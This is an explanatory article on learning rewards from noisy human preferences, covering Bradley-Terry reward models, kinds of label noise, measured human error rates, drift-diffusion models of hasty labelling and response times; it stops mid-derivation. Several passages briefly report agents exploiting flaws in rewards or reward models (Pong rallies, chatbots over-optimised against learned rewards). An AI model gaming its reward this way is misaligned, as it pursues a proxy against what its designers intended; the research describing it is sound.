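# Learning rewards from noisy human preferences: contrastive similarity rewards, Bradley-Terry models and how to evaluate them

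## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and what is a wrong label?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent using people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better, instead of a hand-written reward. A labeller watches a few hundred pairs of short recordings of the agent and picks the better one in each pair. An algorithm then fits a scoring rule to these choices and trains the agent to score well under it. Researchers have applied this method to simulated robots, video games and the fine-tuning of large language models.

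Some of the choices are wrong because labellers hurry, lack expertise, or face two clips that look almost the same. Most methods turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) proposes an alternative, SARA, which drops the pairings and rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred clips as a group. Judging whether SARA handles wrong labels better requires understanding the standard method and what counts as a wrong label.

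### State, action, policy, reward, return

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a simulated two-dimensional robot with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, joined by three hinges. The goal is for it to hop to the right. At each step of 0.008 seconds, the agent receives the *state*, which consists of eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the three joint angles, and six velocities. It then chooses an *action*, three numbers that set the torque at each hinge. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and the agent learns by changing it.

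After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, a single number. For the hopper it is

$$r = 1 + \text{forward speed} - 0.001 \times (\text{sum of squared torques}),$$

where the robot earns the constant 1 only while it stays healthy, which roughly means upright: torso above a height of 0.7 and tilted by less than 0.2 radians. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The *return* is the total reward over the episode. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, in which a factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes distant rewards count for a little less.

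Even this short formula involves design choices. A hopper that balances on the spot until time runs out collects about 1,000 points, and only the weights on the three terms make moving score higher than standing. Rewards are harder to write for tasks outside the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings and nobody knows quite which function. Precise rewards can also require extra hardware, such as motion trackers or thermal cameras, and they combine several aims (speed, energy, posture) into one number. Agents also exploit gaps in the reward, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes how they find ways to a high return that the designer neither expected nor intended.

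One way around the problem is to show the agent what to do, but few people can control a one-legged robot through its joint torques. Recognising when it hops well is much easier. Christiano and colleagues taught the robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The labeller compares *segments*, short stretches cut out of longer recordings. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected the data that matter most here for *Preference Transformer*. Their segments are 100 steps long and play as three-second videos. The written instructions for the hopper were to favour the robot that moves further to the right while using little energy, to mark down a robot that lands unsteadily even if it has travelled further, and to settle near-ties by distance. The labeller says which segment is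 better or that they are equal. Christiano and colleagues also let people declare two segments incomparable, and discarded those pairs. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people compared segments much more consistently than they scored them.

The learning method never sees the instructions. It sees only the answers, so the standard behind them is a *hidden criterion* that it has to recover. The usual tool is a *reward model*, a neural network $\hat r$ that assigns a number to each state and action, combined with the Bradley-Terry assumption about how scores produce choices:

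$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right)}$$

$\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^0$ are the two segments, and $\succ$ means "wins against". The state and action at step $t$ of segment $\sigma^1$ are $s_t^1$ and $a_t^1$, and likewise for $\sigma^0$ with superscript 0. $\exp$ is the exponential function. The left-hand side is the probability that the labeller picks $\sigma^1$, and each sum is a segment's total reward.

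Suppose the totals are 3 for $\sigma^1$ and 2 for $\sigma^0$. The probability that the labeller picks $\sigma^1$ is $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference between the totals, through the S-shaped logistic function. Chess ratings similarly convert a gap in Elo points into a chance of winning. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero before using them.

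Fitting the network means choosing its parameters so that the observed answers come out as probable. Code the label $y$ as 1 if $\sigma^1$ won, 0 if $\sigma^0$ won, and 0.5 for "equal". The *cross-entropy loss* for one comparison is

$$-\,y \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \;-\; (1-y)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1],$$

and training lowers its average over all labelled pairs. With totals of 3 and 2, a label in favour of $\sigma^1$ costs 0.31 and a label in favour of $\sigma^0$ costs 1.31. To reduce the larger cost, training pushes the two totals together and then past each other, and it does so whether or not the label was a mistake. An "equal" label costs 0.81 here and least (0.69) when the totals match, so it pulls them together and no further.

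*PrefO2O* (2026), a method for carrying preferences over from recorded data to live training, still starts from this set-up of segment pairs with an indifference label, a Bradley-Terry reward model and the cross-entropy loss.

### From the reward model to a policy

The fitted reward model replaces the missing reward. It can score behaviour that no labeller has watched, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can use its scores to train a policy.

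How the parts fit together depends on whether the agent can still act. In *online* learning it can, and training repeats a loop in which the policy produces new behaviour, people compare samples of it, the reward model trains on their answers, and the policy trains on the updated scores. Fresh labels matter because the behaviour keeps changing. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

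*Offline* reinforcement learning has no loop. Somebody recorded a dataset in the past, and the policy must come from that. The pipeline runs once, in a straight line:

1. Draw pairs of segments from the dataset and have people label them.
2. Fit the reward model to the labels.
3. Use the model to write a reward next to every step in the dataset, labelled or not.
4. Train a policy on the dataset with those rewards.

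For one of the hopper datasets below, 100 labelled pairs contain at most 20,000 steps, but the reward model has to score about two million. A flaw in the model therefore affects the rewards of many steps outside the clips that caused it.

When training the policy, standard algorithms estimate the value of every action the agent might take. Their estimates can be far too high for actions that never occur in the dataset, and the agent cannot try those actions to correct them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids this problem with a method, IQL, that never evaluates such actions. IQL fits two functions. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, computed as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. $V(s)$ estimates the return from state $s$ if the agent takes one of the *better* actions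 recorded there. IQL fits $V$ to $Q$ with an asymmetric squared error. At a setting of 0.9, for example, falling below $Q$ counts nine times as much as exceeding it by the same amount. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose $Q$ exceeds $V$. IQL is convenient for comparing reward models because it uses the reward only to compute $Q$, so an experimenter can swap one model for another and leave everything else unchanged.

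### The test bed

Rajaram and colleagues ran their main experiments offline, on datasets from the public benchmark *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). The benchmark is still in use, and *Minari* (2026), a library of reinforcement learning data, hosts 31 D4RL datasets. Eight of the benchmark's datasets are relevant here.

| Dataset | Contents | Labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay, walker2d-medium-replay | Everything a learning agent did on its way to middling skill | 500 each |
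| hopper-medium-expert, walker2d-medium-expert | Half expert behaviour, half much weaker behaviour | 100 each |
| kitchen-partial | People steering a robot arm among kitchen objects; some recordings complete the whole task | 100 |
| kitchen-mixed | The same, but no recording completes the whole task | 100 |
| pen-human | 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand twirling a pen | 100 |
| pen-cloned | Half those demonstrations, half runs of a policy that imitates them | 100 |

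The walker is similar to the hopper but has two legs. Each step of data, counting state and action together, contains 14 numbers for the hopper, 23 for the walker and 69 for the kitchen. Kim and colleagues supplied the labels for the hopper, the walker and the pen, and another research group supplied them for the kitchen. Both groups used specialists who followed stated criteria, not crowd workers.

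The reward model learns without access to the simulator's own reward, the *true reward*, which is used afterwards for evaluation. Fu and colleagues rescale returns so that 0 is the average for random actions and 100 is the average for an expert. Their hopper expert collects about 3,234 points per episode, so the robot that merely stands still would score nearly a third of the way from 0 to 100.

Rajaram and colleagues used the Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues as their representative Bradley-Terry reward model. A plain reward model scores each step from only the current state and action, and counts all steps equally. The Preference Transformer also takes earlier steps into account, and it learns weights so that decisive moments, such as a stumble, count for more. The weighted totals go through the same logistic formula, and training minimises the same loss. In Kim and colleagues'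 tests with human labels on hopper-medium-replay, IQL reached an average score of 84.5 with the Preference Transformer's reward, 83.1 with the true reward and 11.6 with a plain model's reward. On walker2d-medium-replay, however, the plain model did as well as the transformer, scoring 72.1 against 71.3.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

An error rate is the share of labels that contradict a reference ordering of the segments, and papers use different reference orderings. The term "noise" refers to at least four separate things.

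A **slip** is an answer the labeller would take back at once, because they saw which hopper did better but pressed the wrong key. The probability of a slip does not depend on how much the clips differ in reward. Lee and colleagues simulate slips by flipping their simulated labellers' answers with a fixed probability, 10 percent in their benchmark. The Bradley-Terry formula alone cannot represent slips, because it makes wrong answers extremely rare when the gap in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so with this assumption even the most lopsided comparison gets a wrong answer 5 percent of the time.

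A **guess** happens when two clips are nearly as good as each other and the labeller picks one anyway. The chance of picking the worse clip depends on the gap between their totals. In the simulated labellers of Lee and colleagues, a constant $\beta$ multiplies both totals in the formula. For totals of 3 and 2, a labeller with $\beta = 1$ picks the worse clip 27 percent of the time, one with $\beta = 5$ does so less than 1 percent of the time, and one with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random. The Bradley-Terry model's probabilities already account for guesses. An "equal" button removes some of them if people use it.

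**Disagreement** occurs when two people judge by different standards. If one cares most about a steady landing and the other about distance, their pooled labels contradict each other even though neither person made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues listed inconsistency between contractors among the possible reasons why human labels often worked slightly less well than synthetic ones on Atari games.

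A labeller may also use a **criterion that differs from the simulator's reward**. Kim and colleagues compared their own answers with those of a script that always picks the segment with the higher true reward, and found high disagreement on every task. In one pair, the script preferred a segment in which a four-legged robot in a maze had got closer to the goal but was lying on its back. The human did not, which seems reasonable. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradict the true reward in 60 percent of comparisons for pen-human and 55 percent for pen-cloned, and attributes this to poor labels. That may be right, but careful labellers with a different standard could produce the same counts. Random choice would give 50 percent, and with about 100 pairs per dataset, neither figure is far enough above that to show which explanation is correct.

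Only slips and guesses are errors by the labeller's own standard. Showing the same person the same pair again would reveal many of them, but a labeller who was using a different criterion would give the same answer again.

The robustness experiments on SARA add errors of the first type. Rajaram and colleagues flipped 10, 20 or 40 percent of the non-neutral human labels at random. This is *uniform noise*, because every non-neutral label is equally likely to be flipped. The flips come on top of any errors in the original labels, so even the "0 percent" condition, where no labels were flipped, may contain wrong ones. If 10 percent of the original labels were wrong, flipping a random 20 percent would leave 26 percent wrong.

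## How often are human labels wrong, and what does haste do to them?

Whether a human label counts as wrong depends on what it is checked against. Researchers have checked labels against the simulator's reward, the same person's answer on another day, and other people's answers. The labels disagreed with these references in about a third to 60 percent of comparisons, but the rates measure different kinds of disagreement.

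### Labels that contradict the true reward

The highest error rates are 60 percent for pen-human and 55 percent for pen-cloned, which *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* attributes to poor labels. Carelessness alone cannot push the expected rate above 50 percent. A labeller who answers at random in a fraction $q$ of comparisons and agrees with the reward in the rest has an expected error rate of $q/2$, which reaches 50 percent only when every answer is random. A labeller who exceeds 50 percent over many comparisons must be responding to something in the clips that is negatively correlated with the reward.

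A human label can contradict the simulator's reward without being a mistake. The person may be using a different criterion, such as favouring a smooth, controlled twirl when the simulator rewards getting the pen to its target. The total reward over a short clip can also be a poor guide to which clip shows better behaviour. If the simulator gives a reward at every step for a pen close to its target, a clip that starts with the pen already in place will outscore one in which the hand does most of the difficult turning, even though a person could reasonably prefer the second.

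With so few pairs, guessing could explain both figures, but they almost certainly did not come from labellers who mostly agreed with the reward. If labellers contradicted the reward 30 percent of the time in the long run, fewer than one in a million samples of 100 pairs would contain 55 or more contradictions.

The paper supports its reading with an experiment on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot with four tasks (walk, run, stand and jump). A script labels the pairs from the true reward, so every label that the experimenters flip is certainly an error. The paper's own method, FB-PbRL, learns a general representation of the robot's behaviour before it uses any labels. Its scores declined gradually up to a flip rate of 20 percent and stayed above every rival's. As the rate approached 50 percent, scores dropped for both FB-PbRL and DPPO, a rival that trains a policy on preferences without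 a reward model, and the gap between the two shrank. The paper concludes that the quality of the human labels is what mainly limits FB-PbRL on the pen tasks.

That conclusion needs an extra assumption. Any method should fail on labels flipped at random half the time, because they contain no information, but the pen labels may not be random in this way. An algorithm could easily learn the criterion of a labeller who contradicted the reward every time, because that labeller would be perfectly consistent. The policies that FB-PbRL trained on the pen labels scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, which would be surprising if the labels favoured worse performance on the task. However, FB-PbRL could score well while learning little from the labels, because the datasets contain skilled demonstrations and, on the pen tasks, it also rewards the policy for imitating the recorded actions. Training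 on a shuffled copy of the same labels would show how much they contribute.

### Labels that contradict each other

Asking the same person to judge a pair twice removes the need for an outside reference, because the labeller's own standard serves as one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to queries from their own chat histories, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent.

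Different people agree with each other at a similar rate. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) hired crowd workers to compare chatbot answers. They screened 34 candidates with a 25-question test and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' answers more than 70 percent of the time. Even after this selection, a worker agreed with the majority of three others in 66 percent of comparisons.

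Neither percentage is an accuracy. When two answers conflict at least one is wrong, but two wrong answers agree. Suppose each comparison has one right answer and each response is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two responses then agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2,$$

and an agreement of 68 percent corresponds to $e = 0.20$. The calculation for a majority of three is similar, except that the majority is itself sometimes wrong.

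| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, three days apart | 68.0% | 20% |
| The same, for answers first called "much better" | 73.9% | 15% |
| The same, for answers first called "slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% |
| One crowd worker and the majority of three others | 66% | 26% |

The second and third rows fit the idea that many wrong labels are guesses between near-equals, but they contain only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. In the first row, sampling error alone allows an error rate anywhere from about 12 to 31 percent. The implied rate is also too high because a change from "A slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a disagreement, even though the person hasn't reversed their preference. If people remembered their first answers and repeated them, that would hide errors and make the rate too low.

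The crowd-worker figure has a different weakness. Two workers can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they value different things, and the formula counts both as error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2020 study in which different values probably mattered. Researchers choosing among four options agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 25 percent. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another. Labellers who shared the researchers' standard and applied it with the same care would have agreed with them about 60 percent of the time, so these labellers were either less careful or using a different standard. We can't tell which from the agreement rates.

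All of these people were comparing texts. Specialists with written criteria labelled the robot clips in the D4RL experiments, and they may have been more consistent than crowd workers judging chatbot answers.

### Where "25 percent" and "5 to 38 percent" come from

Papers on noisy preferences often justify their experiments with a figure for how often humans err, commonly 25 percent. Dubois and colleagues used that figure as a setting in a simulation. They wanted a cheap substitute for crowd workers, so they built 13 simulated annotators by prompting language models in different ways, then flipped 25 percent of the simulated answers at random.

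Dubois and colleagues added the flips to reproduce a pattern they had seen with human labels. As they trained chatbots harder against a reward model fitted to human labels, people liked the results more at first and then less, because the chatbots had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Labels from the varied simulated annotators with random flips reproduced this decline, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. Dubois and colleagues also measured how often a held-out label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 0.35 for humans, 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt and 0.26 for the 13 simulated annotators without flips. Adding the flips raised the last rate to 0.43, somewhat above the human rate.

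Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did not measure human error either. They cited Stiennon and colleagues (2020) for the claim that annotators often disagree about 25 percent of the time, and Dubois and colleagues, among others, for higher rates. They then mislabelled 25 percent of a dataset that a large reward model had labelled, which treats the disagreement rate as an error rate. By the formula above, two equally reliable people who disagree in 25 percent of comparisons are each wrong in about 15 percent.

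The wider range comes from Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, who compared Bradley-Terry models with ordinary classifiers. They simulated the annotator with a program. A trained reward model scores two chatbot answers, and the program chooses between them by the Bradley-Terry formula with a constant $\beta$ multiplying the scores, like the simulated labellers of Lee and colleagues. Six values of $\beta$ between 0.5 and 10 produced error rates from 38 percent down to 5 percent. They describe this range as realistic and cite three papers in support, including those by Coste and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues. The range is reasonable to test because it contains the rates in the table above, but they set it by choosing $\beta$, not by measuring how often people make errors.

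Under this formula, a labeller's error rate also depends on how much the rewards differ within each pair, so no single rate can describe a labeller. Suppose a labeller has $\beta = 1$ and the gaps in reward follow a bell curve around zero. The labeller gets about 67 percent of the pairs right if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and about 78 percent if it is 2. A dataset that mixes expert and clumsy behaviour should therefore produce fewer wrong labels than one in which all the clips look alike, even if the same person labels both.

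### A model of hasty decisions

Psychologists describe quick choices between two options with the *drift-diffusion model*. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option at an average speed $v$, while random noise of strength $s$ pushes it up and down. When it reaches $+a$ the person picks the better option, and when it reaches $-a$ the person picks the worse one. The drift $v$ is large when one clip is clearly better. The boundary $a$ represents caution, meaning how much evidence the person wants before answering. The model gives

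$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right),$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from zero.

In the model, a hastier labeller has a smaller boundary $a$. With $v = s = 1$, a labeller with $a = 1$ takes 0.76 time units on average and is wrong 12 percent of the time, while one with $a = 0.5$ takes 0.23 units and is wrong 27 percent of the time. Halving the boundary therefore cuts the average time by more than two thirds but more than doubles the error rate.

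The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model in another notation. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) set the drift to the difference in reward between the two options and the noise to 1. They point out that the model then reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry if you ignore response times. The constant $\beta$ that multiplies the rewards is $2a/s^2$. Halving the boundary $a$ halves $\beta$, from 2 to 1 in the example, so a labeller who hurries appears less rational.

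The next table gives the model's predictions for pairs with different gaps in reward.

| Gap in reward ($v$) | Wrong answers, careful ($a=1$) | Mean time | Wrong answers, hasty ($a=0.5$) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.92 | 38% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.48 | 12% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.25 | 2% | 0.12 |

Haste of this kind adds errors mainly when the two clips are close in quality. Even a hasty labeller rarely misjudges a pair in which one clip is clearly better. Rajaram and colleagues, however, flipped labels equally often on both kinds of pair. If real labellers err the way the model predicts, this uniform flipping imitates haste imperfectly.

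Hasty labellers also produce more labels, and we can use the model to calculate how much that helps. Suppose that before the labeller answers, either clip is equally likely to be the better one. At a gap of 1, a careful answer then provides 0.47 bits of information about which clip is better, and a hasty answer provides 0.16 bits. Per unit of decision time, the hasty labeller provides slightly more information, 0.69 bits against 0.62. But a labeller also has to watch the clips. If watching takes one time unit per pair, the careful labeller provides 0.27 bits per unit and the hasty one 0.13. Video clips take seconds to play, so rushing the decision saves little time and loses much of the information.

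### Other ways that haste could cause errors

Haste can do more than lower the boundary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that spoil preference data, because hurried annotators may rely on rules of thumb or superficial features. A labeller short of time might judge the hopper by distance alone and miss an unsteady landing, despite written instructions to mark it down. Because this labeller would consistently favour robots that travel far but stumble, collecting more labels under the same pressure would not average out the mistake, and showing the same pair twice would not reveal it.

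*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a related mathematical account, in which each comparison has its own multiplier on the reward gap. The multiplier is small when the difference between the options is hard to notice. People therefore split nearly evenly both when the options are about equal and when one is much better for a reason that takes effort to see. A Bradley-Terry model infers a small reward gap in both cases.

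Xing shows that this can put the learned rewards in the wrong order even when most people answer each comparison correctly. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. B beats C by a wide margin because its advantage is obvious, while A beats C only narrowly because its advantage is subtle. A Bradley-Terry model fits one score per option to all the results, so it can rank B above A because B did so much better against C. Time pressure could plausibly have this effect on comparisons of robot clips if it hides some faults, such as a brief stumble, more than others, such as covering only a short distance.

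Haste could lower $\beta$, make labellers rely on rules of thumb or make their attention uneven, and each would call for a different remedy. The evidence on which of these happens is indirect. According to a 2010 psychology paper by Milosavljevic and colleagues, the drift-diffusion model can account for accuracy and reaction times in value-based choices under both high and low time pressure. This supports the idea that haste lowers the boundary in simple choices. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues cite the paper in their work on response times, described below. A search found no experiments that imposed time limits on preference labellers, so the effect of time pressure on learned rewards is inferred from models and from other kinds of choices.

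### Can response times reveal how strong a preference is?

The drift-diffusion model predicts that people answer quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close. If that holds for preference labels, response times could help separate clear judgements from guesses, and recording them takes almost no effort.

The prediction holds for simple visual judgements. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew which bar was closer and by how much. The mean response time was 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A rough calculation suggests that the model fits these times. Given how quickly accuracy rose with the gap, the model predicts that a decision at the largest gap takes about 55 percent as long as one on a tie.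 The observed means match that ratio if participants spent about 0.4 seconds of every response seeing the bars and pressing the key.

A single response time nevertheless provides little information. Xing estimates that it provides 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, out of at most two bits, because there were four possible sizes. The choice provides only 0.0001 bits about the size, but 0.33 bits about which bar was closer. Participants also differed greatly in how quickly their accuracy rose with the gap; the rate was six times as high for the sharpest as for the least sharp. This task had a correct answer, so it differs considerably from judging whether one robot moves better than another.

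Sawarni and colleagues worked out how a reward model could use such data. Code the choice as $Y = 1$ for the first option and $Y = -1$ for the second, and let $T$ be the decision time. With the boundary fixed at 1, the drift-diffusion model implies that

$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{\text{average of } Y}{\text{average of } T}.$$

In the careful example above, the average of $Y$ is $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$ and the average time is also 0.76, so dividing the first by the second gives the correct gap of 1. Decision times help most with lopsided pairs, where nearly everyone picks the same option. For these pairs, more choices add almost no information about how much better that option is, but the decision time keeps shrinking as the gap grows.

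In practice each pair usually gets one answer, so the average time for a pair has to come from a second model, and that model will make mistakes. The obvious loss function, $(Y - \hat r\,\hat t)^2$, where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward gap and $\hat t$ the estimated average time, passes those mistakes straight on to the reward. Sawarni and colleagues replace it with

$$\left(Y - (T - \hat t)\,\tilde r - \hat r\,\hat t\right)^2,$$

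where $\tilde r$ is a preliminary estimate of the reward gap from the choices alone. The added term cancels the first-order effect of errors in both $\hat t$ and $\tilde r$, so small errors in either hardly disturb the final estimate. For rewards that are linear in the features of the options, they prove that the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows far more slowly. It also won in their experiments, which included a set of about 500,000 text-to-image examples. But they generated all the response times with the drift-diffusion model, so the data fitted the method's assumptions by construction.

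Haste also distorts this method's estimates. Sawarni and colleagues treat the boundary $a$ as known, but show that when it is unknown, the method recovers the reward gap divided by $a$. For the hasty labeller with $a = 0.5$, the average of $Y$ is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23, so the estimated gap is their ratio, 2, instead of the true value of 1. A fast answer may come from a strong preference or from an impatient person, and pooling the times of careful and hasty labellers confuses the two.

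That matters when response times are used to combine the labels of people who disagree. If two labellers slightly prefer a steady hopper and a third strongly prefers a fast one, a majority vote favours the steady hopper, but the average of their rewards may favour the fast one. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to measure the strength of each preference, and from that estimates the average reward without bias. An impatient third labeller could appear to have a strong preference unless the method allowed for differences in caution.

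*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. It ranks each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. Only the order of the times is used, so an annotator who is slow at everything doesn't affect the ranking. With simulated response times, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data.

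Real response times worked much less well. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a set of text comparisons by 227 crowd workers with four annotations per pair. They found that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength. Other signals did better with the same method. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking them by whether annotators had called their preference clear or slight raised it by 0.6 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

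Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation form may be to blame. MultiPref's workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several separate qualities and write justifications, and the recorded time may include all of that. Differences in reading speed and text length could add more noise, although the method sorted comparisons by length to limit this. For robot control, Kaufmann and colleagues measured preference strength by differences in the simulator's reward, so they did not test response times there. Response times are also harder to interpret for video clips, because a labeller who lets a three-second clip finish before answering will take at least three seconds over even the most obvious pair.

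## What do wrong labels do to a Bradley-Terry reward model?

The harm a wrong label does depends on how the reward model currently scores the pair and on how many correct labels cover the same behaviour. Uniform noise mostly shrinks the learned rewards when labels are unlimited, but it can do much more damage when a large neural network is trained on a few hundred labels.

### The push from a single label

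Suppose segment $\sigma^1$ really is better than $\sigma^0$, and the reward model gives it a total that is higher by $D$. Write $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic function. The loss is $-\log \text{sigmoid}(D)$ for a correct label and $-\log \text{sigmoid}(-D)$ for a wrong one, and the slopes are

$$\frac{d}{dD}\big[-\log \text{sigmoid}(D)\big] = -\,\text{sigmoid}(-D), \qquad \frac{d}{dD}\big[-\log \text{sigmoid}(-D)\big] = \text{sigmoid}(D).$$

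Training moves the gap $D$ against the slope of the loss, so the correct label pushes $D$ up with weight $\text{sigmoid}(-D)$ and the wrong label pushes it down with weight $\text{sigmoid}(D)$.

| Gap $D$ | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 |

Rajaram and colleagues say that wrong labels corrupt a Bradley-Terry model because this ratio "blows up" for large reward differences. The ratio is exactly $e^D$, so it does grow without limit, but it does so because the correct label's weight shrinks towards zero. A label that already matches the model's prediction has little effect. The wrong label's weight never exceeds 1. A squared-error loss would be more sensitive to wrong labels, because its gradient grows in proportion to the error.

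The ratio still matters late in training, when the model already fits most of the labels. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong, and the model ranks all 100 pairs correctly with a gap of 3. The 90 correct labels have a combined weight of $90 \times 0.047 = 4.3$ and the 10 wrong ones have $10 \times 0.953 = 9.5$, so the wrong labels contribute more than two-thirds of the total weight.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out the same weakness in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the logistic loss to a language model without fitting a separate reward model. ROPO's loss gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, which also makes wrong labels easier to filter out.

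If many people label the same pair, the reward gap $D$ settles where the pushes from correct and wrong labels balance, which happens when $e^D$ equals the ratio of correct to wrong labels. If one label in 21 is wrong, for example, the gap settles at about 3.

### Uniform noise with unlimited labels

Let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate, and let $p$ be the probability that the labeller would otherwise pick $\sigma^1$. The recorded label favours $\sigma^1$ if the labeller picked it and no flip occurred, or if the labeller picked $\sigma^0$ and a flip did occur. The probability of this is

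$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon.$$

Liang and colleagues derive the same expression for DPO. Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. Noise therefore multiplies every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 50 percent, the better segment still wins more often than it loses, so with enough labels on a pair, the model will put the two segments in the right order.

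The gap comes out too small, however. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one pair alone learns a gap of $\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. At an error rate of 20 percent, the results are:

| True gap | Chance of a correct label without flips | With flips | Fitted gap | Share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 49% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 | 41% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 79.6% | 1.36 | 27% |

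If all the gaps shrank by the same factor, it would do little harm, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. But large gaps shrink by a larger factor than small ones, which distorts trade-offs. If a fall is really five times as bad as a slow step, the fitted gaps make it look only 2.4 times as bad.

Uneven shrinkage also means no single set of rewards fits all the labels. Take three segments with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labels comparing neighbours imply a gap of 0.57, so the best and worst segments should be 1.14 apart, but labels comparing those two directly imply 0.99. With equally many labels on each pair, fitting all three pairs together puts neighbours 0.52 apart and the best and worst 1.04 apart. More labels will not remove the discrepancy, because no set of rewards produces all three label probabilities under the Bradley-Terry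 formula.

Noise that comes from the Bradley-Terry formula itself causes no such misfit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates less reliable labellers by raising a "temperature", which has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. Doubling the temperature halves all the gaps, so a labeller who judged a pair correctly 90 percent of the time now does so 75 percent of the time. Uniform flips at a rate of about 19 percent would have the same effect on that pair. But if the labeller judged a pair correctly 99 percent of the time, doubling the temperature leaves 91 percent of labels correct, while the flips leave 81 percent.

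The distortion is greatest for a labeller who would otherwise never be wrong. Then $p = 1$ for every pair, however small the true gap, and the labels favour the better segment at a rate of $1-\varepsilon$. Each pair fitted alone gets the same gap,

$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

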